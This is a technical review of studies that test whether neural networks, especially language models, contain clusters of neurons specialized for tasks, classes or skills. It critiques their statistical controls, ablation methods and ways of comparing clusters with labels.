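A language model has no fixed list of classes, so researchers compare its clusters with categories they choose, such as tasks, topics or cognitive skills. A mismatch is harder to interpret than in an image classifier, because the model may be organized by categories the researchers did not include. Studies so far have found some relation between groups of neurons and tasks, but almost none between cognitive skills and the parts of the model that support them. No study has found an ordinary language model with a separate module for each task.

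### Early evidence from T5

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied two early Google language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers consist of separate groups of neurons called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to one of them. T5 has no experts, so the researchers clustered the neurons in each layer into 16 groups after training.

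They wrote 576 yes-or-no tests of three kinds: 529 on distinguishing two senses of a word, 39 on recognizing true facts, and eight on standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each test, they selected the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted the answer. They called a group "functional" for one kind of test if it contained more of the selected neurons than expected by chance (*p* < 0.001). This table shows the percentage of groups in T5 that were functional.

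| | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained network, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained network, clusters | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

With a threshold of 0.001, only about 0.1% of random groups should pass, but in the trained network a quarter of them passed for word senses. This happened because the p-value is valid only if each test selects its neurons independently, and related tests often select the same ones. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, for example, the expected number of selections per group over the 529 tests would be about 1,025, with a standard deviation of 31. One neuron that ranks in the top 1% for 100 of the tests adds 100 selections to its group, enough to make the group significant.

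The clusters therefore need to be compared with the random groups in the same network. The difference is modest for word senses (33.8% against 25.2%) but large for tasks (12.0% against 0.7%). The difference for tasks is also large between Switch Transformer's experts and random groups (21.9% against 0.3%).

This is evidence that neurons useful for language tasks are concentrated in certain groups. However, the clusters may contain neurons that are near-copies of each other, which could produce some of the concentration even for meaningless tests. Shuffling the answers within each test and selecting the neurons again would measure this effect. The untrained networks can't show how large it is, because the researchers divided them only into random groups.

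Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the T5 clusters that best predicted the answers to four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the clusters in the last four layers lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Above 6%, disturbing clusters did more damage than disturbing an equal share of the most predictive individual neurons. But this was also true on five tasks that were not used to choose the clusters. The clusters seem to matter for language tasks in general, which doesn't show that each task has its own cluster.

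Choosing experts by task had a small effect in Switch Transformer. After further training, the model averaged 74.5% on seven tasks using only the functional experts and 72.8% using the same number of other experts. The researchers acknowledge that their three kinds of test overlap and may not suit the way these models are organized.

### Linking cognitive skills to blocks of weights

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) took their categories from cognitive science. They listed 53 skills under four broad functions: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They studied Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another chat model from the Llama family.

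Their units are blocks of weights, not neurons. Each layer has four blocks in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and three in the feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. Each block in a model of this size has roughly 17 or 45 million weights.

The researchers linked skills to blocks through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each set and listed the skills that each question required. A program called LLM-Pruner then estimated which weights mattered least for each set and removed them. The strength of the link between skill *i* and block *k* is

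$$W_{ik} = \sum_j q_{ij}\,(1 - |\Delta_j|)\,f_{jk}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the number of questions in set *j* that need the skill, $\Delta_j$ is the change in accuracy after pruning, and $f_{jk}$ is the fraction of the block's weights that survive. For example, suppose 80 questions in one set need reading, accuracy changes by 0.1, and 90% of a block survives. This set contributes 80 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65, to the link between reading and that block.

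The researchers built two networks from these links. In one, two skills are strongly tied if they depend on the same blocks, and in the other, two blocks are strongly tied if the same skills depend on them. They looked for communities in both networks with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with high modularity. Because its results vary from run to run, they ran it 100 times on the block network and grouped the blocks that it most often put together.

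### Skill communities did not match the four functions

The first test compared the communities of skills with the four functions. For all three models, two pruning strategies and every amount of pruning, the ARI was between about −0.05 and 0.08. Adjusted mutual information was between about −0.05 and 0.10.

These scores are close to what shuffled labels would give. With 53 skills and three or four communities of similar size, shuffled ARIs have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A score of 0.08 would be fairly unusual if it were the only score, but it is the highest of many. A weak relation is still possible. If 28% of the skills followed the four functions and the rest were unrelated, the ARI would average only about 0.08.

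The method may also have been unable to detect a relation. If pruning kept the same fraction of each block for every set of questions, all skills would have the same pattern of links and differ only in overall strength. Louvain groups nodes whose links are stronger than their totals predict, so any clusters it found would reflect only noise.

Bhandari and colleagues tried to show that pruning depended on the questions by grouping the 174 pruned models with k-means and testing whether the groups differed. They found significant differences, but k-means forms groups that differ, so the test is circular in the way that selective inference was designed to correct. They also found that the groups differed from randomly pruned models. This comparison is sounder, but it shows only that LLM-Pruner does not remove weights at random.

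The labels are another weak point. The list of skills includes "auditory processing speed" and "echoic memory" (brief memory for sounds), which a written question can hardly require. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to label the skills each question needs, and a person solving the question might use different skills from the model. Better labels could therefore give a different result.

### Block communities did differ in their skills

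The researchers' second test was for whether communities of blocks differ in their mix of skills. A chi-squared test gave *p* < 0.05 in every condition, and they concluded that each community has a distinct skill distribution.

This can be true even if the skills do not group by function. Suppose two communities of blocks have these invented totals for four skills:

| | Working memory | Semantic memory | Reading | Writing |
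|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Community 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

The communities have very different mixes of skills (chi-squared = 72, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵). But each has a total of 50 for the two memory skills and 50 for the two language skills, so neither favours memory or language. In the network of skills, working memory would join reading rather than semantic memory.

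However, the significant result does not establish that the blocks specialize. Louvain grouped blocks into communities by the similarity of their links to the skills, so the communities were likely to differ in their skills whatever the skills were. The chi-squared test also assumes independent observations, but each question contributes to the links of every block, and there are at most 174 independent sets of questions.

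A fairer test would keep the pruning results but shuffle the skill counts among the 174 sets of questions, then rebuild the communities and recalculate chi-squared, repeating the process many times. If the shuffled counts gave chi-squared values as high as the original, the differences between communities would not depend on the skills the questions require.

### Fine-tuning the matching blocks

The study's third test is more informative because it uses a matched control. The researchers paired each community of blocks with sets of questions that needed a similar mix of skills. They then trained the model further (fine-tuned it) on those questions, changing only the blocks in that community. For comparison, they fine-tuned an equal number of random blocks of the same types from one or two layers away.

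If the communities specialized in the skills, we would expect training the matching blocks to work better than training random blocks. The weights in the matching blocks did change more, but accuracy was not significantly different. Fine-tuning all the blocks gave the highest accuracy.

This result counts against a useful specialization, but the test has limited power. Each validation set had 100 questions, so at an accuracy of 60% the standard error is about five percentage points. Neighbouring layers may also do similar work, which would make the control blocks nearly as suitable as the matching ones. And fine-tuning tests whether a block can learn a skill, which it might do even if it had no special role beforehand.

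The larger weight changes are not clear evidence of specialization either, since some blocks may change more whichever questions are used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning each community on questions matched to a different community would test this. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that these models store knowledge in a distributed way rather than in strict modules.

### Grouping neurons and texts by activation

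In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They used 8,400 texts, 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Like the biclustering of image classifiers, their method groups neurons and inputs at the same time without using the category labels.

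For each neuron and text, the researchers averaged the size of the activation over all tokens, ignoring its sign. They then rescaled the values so that each neuron had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across texts. The method divides the neurons into groups $U_1, \dots, U_K$ and the texts into groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$, and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts to form a module. It tries to maximize

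$$L = \xi \times B, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on texts in their own module. The balance score *B* is highest when all modules are the same size, and it prevents the method from creating one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest *L*, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

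The method scored higher on *L* than five standard clustering algorithms in every comparison. This is weak evidence that it found better modules, because the other algorithms were not designed to maximize *L*. The following results are for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters. *L* is in millions, and accuracy comes from a separate test described below.

| Number of modules | *L*, k-means | *L*, new method | Accuracy, k-means | Accuracy, new method |
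|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 13.1 | 25.2 | 71% | 75% |
| 15 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 79% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 79% | 82% |

With 20 modules, *L* is more than 20 times as high as with k-means. Nearly all of this difference comes from balance, since average activation within modules is only 12% higher (1.01 against 0.90).

Favoring balanced modules also limits what the method can find. This model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons. With ten modules, *B* was 35.9 million out of a possible 37.1 million, so the modules must have been almost equal in size, with about 53,000 neurons each. A function that depends on a few dozen neurons could not have its own module.

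The modules reflect real structure in the activations. If the activations were independent random numbers, optimizing ten modules would give an average activation of about 0.06, whereas the method reached 0.70. But any property shared by many texts, such as language, length or format, could produce such structure. The researchers also present a heatmap in which neurons are most active on the texts in their own module. The algorithm maximizes this activity, so the heatmap can't show whether the modules correspond to functions.

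### Were the modules compared with independent labels?

The accuracy figures come from a test that does use the seven categories. Yu and colleagues summarized each text as 5 to 20 numbers, the average activation of each module. They trained a simple classifier on 7,000 texts to predict the category from these numbers, then measured its accuracy on the other 1,400. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

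The new method did best in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four module counts and two kinds of classifier. It beat the next-best method by 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The comparisons all used the same 1,400 texts, so the results are not independent. Even so, the modules clearly carry information about the categories, and somewhat more than ordinary clusters do.

That result is weaker than a match between modules and categories, because a classifier can combine the activations of ten modules to recognize mathematics even if no module is specific to mathematics. The test also lacks a comparison with random groups of neurons, which might predict the categories nearly as well. The researchers kept only texts that clearly belonged to one category, which makes the categories easier to separate.

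The researchers did not report the ARI, AMI or any similar score against the categories. They already had the data to calculate the AMI between the method's groups of texts and the seven categories. They could also have assigned each neuron a preferred category and compared these preferences with the modules, using shuffled text labels as the null.

A language model read the texts that most activated each module and then named the module. In an example with five modules, the names included "Short, Direct Queries" and "Non-English Language Content", while others corresponded to programming and creative writing. These names suggest that the modules partly follow the length and language of a text as well as its task. Repeating the analysis on texts of similar length in one language would show how much of the structure remains.

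### Later tests with mixture-of-experts models

In newer mixture-of-experts models, the router can send each token to several experts. The experts are groups of neurons set by the model's design, so the researcher does not have to choose a clustering algorithm or a number of clusters.

Tests on experts still require a suitable null, because an expert that receives few tokens will have an unusual mixture of them by chance. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore compares each expert with a simulated one that receives the same number of tokens, drawn at random from all the tokens in the layer.

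Experts do not seem to follow broad sources of text. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined routing for the Pile, a large collection of text from sources such as scientific papers and computer code. If a source supplies 8% of all tokens, most experts get roughly 8% of their tokens from it. *RouterInterp* notes that experts could still specialize in domains that cut across these sources, or in properties such as syntax.

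Whole experts may also be too coarse a unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the most important neurons for each domain of text and measured the overlap between domains. The overlap was always greater than in a random baseline that selected the same number of neurons from each expert, but smaller than expected if domains differed only in how they used the experts. Two domains that use the same expert therefore rely on partly different neurons within it. The paper used known domains to select the neurons, so this does not show that a clustering algorithm would find them.

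*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, between two models with the same architecture trained on the same trillion tokens. One was a standard mixture-of-experts model. In the other, also called EMO, the router had to choose experts for all the tokens in a document from a shared pool. Documents usually stay on one subject, so this encourages experts to specialize by subject without subject labels.

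The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or history, and tested the models on exam questions about it. With a quarter of the experts, the standard model's score fell by about 10 percentage points and EMO's by about 1. With an eighth, the scores fell by about 15 and 3 points. With all its experts, the standard model scored 42% on MMLU, one of these exams, so a 15-point drop would leave it close to the 25% expected from guessing.

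Wang and colleagues also found that the standard model's experts specialized in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation, while EMO's specialized in subjects such as mathematics and code. A language model can have groups of neurons that follow subjects, but in this comparison they appeared only when training encouraged them. With all its experts in use, EMO scored close to the standard model, at most two points lower on four of five sets of benchmarks and slightly higher on the fifth.

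Shilov and colleagues found communities of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them by intervention. These communities also mostly have low-level functions. A language model labelled 42% of them as promoting common phrases and 20% as suppressing particular tokens, but only 9% as related to a topic.

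## Does removing a cluster harm one class and spare the rest?

A cluster whose neurons all prefer cats may play no part in recognizing cats. Its neurons may respond to fur, for example, while later layers identify cats from other neurons' signals. A high agreement score can't rule this out, because preferred classes are usually based on how neurons respond, not on how later layers use those responses. To find out whether the network uses the cluster, a researcher has to change the cluster's activations and see which answers change.

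### Do networks need class-selective neurons?

Researchers first debated this question for single neurons. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity index with the increase in the network's error over all classes. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had little effect when removed. In networks for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective neuron tended to increase the error less. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Pooling the layers may have strengthened the correlation, because neurons in early layers were both less selective and more damaging to remove.

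Total error can change little even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. Zhou and colleagues removed a neuron that responds to waterfalls from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene, and accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 percentage points. That drop lowers accuracy over all classes by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the neurons in the same layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing random mixtures of neurons did less damage to individual classes, so the result doesn't come merely from picking the worst of 365 noisy numbers.

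The researchers also removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same images to choose the neurons and to measure the drop in accuracy. The comparison with random neurons doesn't correct for this.

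Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the network is trained to minimize:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative *α* discourages selective neurons, and a positive *α* encourages them. The researchers trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting.

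| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | Not significant |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Increasing selectivity lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 at every strength tested, from about 52% to about 25% at *α* = 5.

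Selectivity could have spread across combinations of neurons, where single-neuron measurements would miss it, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. Class-selective combinations may therefore persist in layers close to the output.

Meta AI (2020) asked whether a network needs selectivity to work or only produces it as a by-product. The experiments show that a network can be trained to work well with very little selectivity. This is compatible with the waterfall result, because a network that has learned selective neurons may still depend on them.

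### Measuring damage by cluster and class

To apply the same test to clusters, the researcher makes a table with a row for each cluster and a column for each class. Each cell contains $D_{ij}$, the fall in accuracy on class *j* when cluster *i* is switched off. Here are invented results for two networks, in percentage points:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, cluster 1 removed | 30 | 4 |
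| Network A, cluster 2 removed | 6 | 28 |
| Network B, cluster 1 removed | 40 | 20 |
| Network B, cluster 2 removed | 26 | 6 |

In both networks, removing cluster 1 harms cat classification much more than dog classification. But in network B, removing cluster 2 also harms cat classification more, by the same 20 points. Cat classification is easier to disrupt in that network, and removing cluster 1 does more damage to both classes. A bar chart showing only cluster 1 would make it look like a cat cluster in either network.

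The interaction between cluster and class separates the two cases. It measures how much the difference between the classes depends on which cluster is missing:

$$(D_{11} - D_{12}) - (D_{21} - D_{22})$$

For network A this is 26 − (−22) = 48 points, and for network B it is 20 − 20 = 0.

With more clusters and classes, the researcher calculates the interaction for every cell by removing the average effects of its row and column:

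$$I_{ij} = D_{ij} - \bar{D}_{i\cdot} - \bar{D}_{\cdot j} + \bar{D}_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $\bar{D}_{i\cdot}$ is the average for cluster *i*, $\bar{D}_{\cdot j}$ is the average for class *j*, and $\bar{D}_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the average of the whole table. The layer's score is the sum of the squares of all the $I_{ij}$. To test it, the researcher divides the layer's neurons at random into groups of the same sizes as the clusters, removes each group in turn and calculates the same score. The researcher repeats this many times and ranks the real score against the random ones. With 16 clusters and 99 random divisions, this means running the network on the test images 1,584 times, not counting the runs for the real clusters.

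An interaction can also appear without any selectivity. Suppose removing cluster 1 lowers performance by 40 points on cats and 20 on dogs, and removing cluster 2 lowers it by 20 and 10. The interaction is 10 points, although cats lose twice as much as dogs both times. Comparing the clusters with random groups that do equal total damage would reveal this. Requiring each cluster to do more harm to a different class, as in network A, would also reveal it. Saha and colleagues looked for this pattern, called a double dissociation, in recurrent networks.

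A high score for the layer shows that removing different clusters harms different classes, but those may not be the classes the clusters prefer. To test whether they are, the researcher can use half of the images to form the clusters and name the class each one prefers. On the other half, the researcher calculates the drop on the named class minus the average drop on the other classes, then subtracts the same difference for matched random groups. For cluster 1 in network B, the first difference is 20 points. If removing random groups also harms cats by 20 points more than dogs, the result is zero.

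A recent study of a language model checks for both problems in network B. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contribute most to each domain of tasks. It compares the damage from removing a domain's own neurons with two other results:

- the damage that those neurons do to tasks in other domains, which would be just as large if the neurons mattered for everything
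- the damage that other domains' neurons do to this domain's tasks, which would be just as large if the tasks were easy to disrupt

For every domain, removing that domain's own neurons did the most damage to its tasks. The paper tests the differences by shuffling the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times. This is good evidence that the model has domain-specific neurons but, like other studies that start from known categories, the paper doesn't test clusters.

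The full table also helps when a group serves more than one class, because labeling the group with only the class most damaged by its removal would hide the others. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* describes 26 neurons in an audio model that are specific to both classical music and jazz. Switching them off affected accuracy on particular classes, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

### Necessary, sufficient or redundant

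A cluster is necessary for a class if the network fails on that class without it. It is sufficient if the network still succeeds on the class with the other clusters in the layer switched off. For example, a cluster that detects edges could be necessary for every class without being sufficient for any of them.

Shilov and colleagues turned these ideas into three tests for language models. Each test uses KL divergence to compare the model's prediction before and after an intervention. The last two tests leave on a few neurons that are active on most kinds of text.

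| Test | Neurons switched off in the tested layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the community | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Necessity of the layers | All of them | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community | At most 0.2 |

The second test is needed because some layers hardly affect a given prediction. If switching off whole layers doesn't change the prediction, keeping any six neurons in them will look sufficient.

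Redundancy can hide a cluster's role. Suppose two clusters can each support the recognition of cats. Removing either one lowers accuracy on cats by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 60. An experiment that removes one cluster at a time would wrongly suggest that the network uses neither for cats. A small drop is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a cluster unless the researcher also removes clusters in pairs, or at least the pairs that respond similarly.

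Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons in a real model that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off the other neurons in the same layers and tested all 64 combinations of the six. The average KL divergence was 0.06 with all six on and 4.56 with all six off. Keeping only the strongest neuron on reduced it to 0.68, so that neuron alone produced most of the reduction. Yet removing the same neuron from the full group raised the divergence by no more than 0.01, because the other five compensated. Removing the neurons one at a time would therefore have made all six look unimportant.

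Other groups have no such backup. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What switching a neuron off does to the network

The simplest kind of ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, but the neuron may never normally take that value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every image and a weight of 2 to the "deer" output. It always adds 6 to the deer score, so it carries no information about the image. Setting it to zero lowers the deer score by 6 on every image. The network may then stop recognizing deer while other classes are unharmed, so the damage looks selective.

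Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this error, since the average is also 3. But Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting groups of neurons to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. These networks used neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a neuron outputs zero on most images, setting it to its average gives nearly every image a weak false signal.

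Another method copies the neuron's activation from a different input. The copied value is realistic but can push the network towards a wrong answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, this method caused the largest drops in accuracy, which the paper attributes to the copied values being actively misleading. All three methods supported the same conclusion about the domains.

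When replacing a cluster's activations, it makes sense to copy them all from a single other image, which preserves the usual relations among the neurons. If setting the cluster to zero harms only one class but the other methods harm none, the zeros themselves probably cause the selective damage.

### Networks trained to form clusters

Some researchers build clusters into a network instead of looking for them afterwards. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They divided a layer into four clusters after one round of training, then trained for ten more rounds, penalizing connections between clusters until 99% of the connection weight lay within clusters. According to the paper, the networks performed about as well as ordinary ones.

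The researchers then tested whether each cluster is necessary by turning it "off", which means setting its activations to zero. They tested whether it is sufficient by turning it "on", which means setting the activations of all the other clusters to zero.

In a follow-up, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) assigned neurons to equal-sized blocks by their arbitrary numbering. They concluded that one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. A third recognized ships almost on its own and also helped with airplanes and birds. The training penalty does not use class labels, so it did not explicitly reward dividing the classes among clusters.

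Neither paper prints the accuracies for each class, so these results are read from bar charts. Neither paper reports how many networks the researchers trained or compares the clusters with random groups of neurons. The charts don't include an ordinary network, whose clusters might show some of the same patterns.

The papers describe the CIFAR-10 network as more than 95% accurate on every class. This figure may refer to training images, because such accuracy on new photographs would be surprisingly high for a network with a single convolutional layer of 16 channels.

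The "on" test also gives a score of 100% on deer if the network labels every image "deer" when only one cluster is on, just as the hypothetical damaged network labels everything "frog". A cluster of neurons like the constant one above would produce this result. Turning that cluster off could also reduce accuracy on deer to zero, so it would appear both necessary and sufficient without distinguishing deer from anything else. The researchers could check for this by reporting how often the network labels other animals "deer" when only that cluster is on.

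The evidence that the training made the networks simpler to analyze is stronger. Golechha and colleagues pruned each CIFAR-10 network to the connections needed for one class at a time. The ordinary network needed 33% to 90% more connections than the clustered one, averaging 61% more. Their published figures for handwritten digits average about 38% more.

Golechha and colleagues also compared two versions of the language model GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text with and without the penalty. They considered only predictions that the intact model got right. In the ordinary version, about 30% of these could not be made with any single cluster alone, compared with about 1% in the clustered version. The test shows only that these predictions need at least two clusters, although the researchers describe them as relying on all four.

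Imposed clusters are not evidence about ordinary networks. Here is the share of squared connection weight inside clusters in the language model Pythia-70m, before and after two rounds of training with the penalty:

| Number of clusters | Expected by chance | Ordinary model | After training for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.95 |

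The scores in the third column are probably too low, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that ordinary networks are not modular. Their algorithm clusters a layer's inputs and outputs separately, and the published steps don't include a way to pair the two sets. The best pairing always scores at least as high as chance, so the scores of 0.24 and 0.120 must come from worse pairings. A better pairing could show more structure in the ordinary model.

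Training can also impose clusters that follow the classes. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a digit-recognition network trained with a penalty that pulls each neuron towards responding to a single digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5% however strong the penalty was. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate when only one has clear class clusters, so good performance doesn't indicate how a network is organized. Digits are an easy task, though, and Leavitt and Morcos found that more selective neurons made networks worse at recognizing photographs.

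### Groups found in an ordinary language model

Shilov and colleagues applied their three tests to thousands of communities from Llama-3.1-8B, whose training did not encourage clusters, using about ten million new texts. The results for the six "an" neurons come from 8,000 texts ending in that word:

| Switched off in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the top prediction |
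|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All neurons except four that are usually active | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All neurons except those four and the six | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top prediction had an average probability of 0.57 before the researchers removed any neurons, so these are large effects. For comparison, they removed six random neurons. This is a weak control, because most neurons will have little influence on any particular prediction. Six neurons that strongly influence predictions on other texts would be a stronger control.

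The group passed all three tests on 20,339 texts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows where the group is necessary and sufficient, but not that removing it is harmless elsewhere. A text would not be counted if removing the group did serious damage but the group failed the sufficiency test. To show that the damage is selective, the researchers would also need to report the divergence on texts that don't end in "an".

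The coverage of 10.3% for the whole collection counts every new text on which at least one community passed the tests in at least one layer. Coverage fell to 8.7% when one community had to account for at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Even then, the community explains only what those layers' neurons contribute at the last position in the text, with the rest of the model left intact.

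The first figure depends partly on how many combinations the researchers tried. They tested every run of consecutive entries in a community's list of layers and counted a text if any run passed. A community with neurons in 15 layers has 120 such runs, so a text has many chances to be counted by luck. Only ten of those runs contain at least twelve layers, so luck can inflate the 3.3% figure much less.

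In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared their coverage with that of matched random groups. They swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same, and then ran the same tests, including the search over layers. The shuffled communities covered 2.91% of texts, while the real ones covered 9.94%. Grouping the right neurons together therefore adds about seven percentage points, which neither luck nor the number of combinations can easily explain.

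The 2.91% may not all be due to chance. If a community has only one neuron in a layer, the test on that layer measures only that neuron, which can pass again after shuffling moves it to another community. Passing across many layers should be much harder after shuffling, because a shuffled community would need the right neurons in each layer. But the researchers give no shuffled results for four or twelve layers, so the 8.7% and 3.3% figures have no baseline.

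They also formed communities from the neurons with the highest activations, ignoring the neurons' influence on the prediction. These communities covered only 2.72% of texts, slightly less than the shuffled ones, which had an advantage because they contained neurons from groups that had already passed the tests on at least one text. Even so, when they selected neurons by activation alone, they found far fewer groups that the model demonstrably used.

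## What does it mean when clusters and labels disagree?

Researchers have mostly found weak agreement, or none, between clusters of neurons and classes or tasks. The networks may have no parts devoted to those classes or tasks, but a low score can have several other causes.

### Four explanations for a poor match

Peel and colleagues list four reasons why the groups that an algorithm finds in a network may not match the labels attached to its nodes. Here is a neural network example of each:

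| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The labels are irrelevant to the network's structure | A network learns to tell day from night, and the researcher labels its neurons by dog breed |
| The labels and the clusters capture different aspects of the structure | The clusters follow the left and right halves of the image, but the classes depend on both halves |
| The network has no groups | Every neuron contributes a little to every class, but k-means returns 16 clusters anyway |
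| The algorithm performed poorly | The network has two separate parts, and the algorithm cuts across both |

The example of left and right halves comes from Hod and colleagues' digit-adding networks, where comparing the clusters with the classes would have missed a clear division of labour.

Clusters and labels can also disagree because the clustering algorithm is poor. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) describes small networks trained to steer an agent around a grid, with a penalty on long connections that encouraged separate modules for different directions of movement. The standard Louvain algorithm cut these modules into pieces, partly because it isn't designed for graphs in which connections run only between neighbouring layers. The paper's modified version merges the pieces, and its clusters agree 33.7% better than standard Louvain's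 with clusters based on activations. Part of that gain is automatic, because the method chooses merges that raise this agreement.

Errors in the data can also cause a mismatch. One popular test network links American college football teams that played each other in one season, but its labels are the teams' conferences from a different season. Similarly, neurons can be mislabeled when their preferred classes are estimated from too few images.

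A neural network allows a fifth explanation, because its parts may not consist of whole neurons. In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, only directions across many neurons showed a clear double dissociation. Searching for a better way to assign whole neurons to the two tasks gave a score of 0.08, while directions that did not have to be at right angles scored 0.47, so a better algorithm for clustering neurons would probably not have helped much.

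### Why labels are not ground truth

Researchers often test clustering algorithms on a network of social ties among 34 members of a karate club. The club split into two factions after a dispute, and most researchers treat the factions as the correct clusters.

Peel and colleagues show that this network has at least two good divisions. They used the stochastic blockmodel (SBM), which assumes that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. The factions fit this model well, but a division into well-connected leaders and their followers fits better. The factions fit better under a degree-corrected version of the model, which allows for some members having more ties than others.

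The degree-corrected model is the better method when judged by the factions. If the only recorded labels had been which members were club officers, the ordinary model might have looked better for the same social ties. A score against labels therefore depends on both the algorithm and the choice of labels, so a low score could be due to either. The same problem arises with neurons, because one method might separate neurons with strong connections from those with weak ones, while another separates neurons that serve different classes.

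A good match between clusters and labels can also mislead. Many algorithms split a network of American political blogs into liberal and conservative camps, and researchers have taken this as a sign of success. Later analysis found substantial subgroups within each camp, which researchers had missed partly because the two-camp answer was so appealing. Neuron clusters that match "animals" and "vehicles" could hide finer groups in the same way.

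### Two theorems about finding the true groups

Peel and colleagues also prove that a network alone can't determine its true groups, because processes with different groups can produce the same network. For example, any network could have come from a process with a single group, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, or from one in which every node is its own group and a fixed rule specifies each link.

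Despite the theorem, some divisions can still be more plausible or useful than others. The proof relies on two extreme divisions, the second of which only restates the network. We can also still know the true groups when we built the network ourselves.

Their other main result is a "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that every algorithm has the same average accuracy, measured by AMI, over all possible community-detection problems. An algorithm that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

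The theorem needs a score that doesn't favour some answers in advance. Three neurons can be divided in five ways. Suppose an algorithm ignores the data and always gives the same answer, while each of the five divisions is equally likely to be correct:

| Answer the algorithm always gives | Average NMI | Average AMI |
|---|---|---|
| All three neurons together | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One pair and one single neuron | 0.46 | 0 |
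| All three neurons separate | 0.66 | 0.20 |

NMI gives an algorithm a higher score for putting every neuron in its own cluster. AMI gives no clustering an advantage except the two extremes, one cluster for all neurons and one cluster per neuron. Their advantage is one divided by the number of possible clusterings, which is only 1/115,975 with ten neurons. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (McCarthy, Chen and Ebner, 2019) therefore describes the original result as correct only in the limit of large networks, and proves an exact version by changing the random model used to correct for chance.

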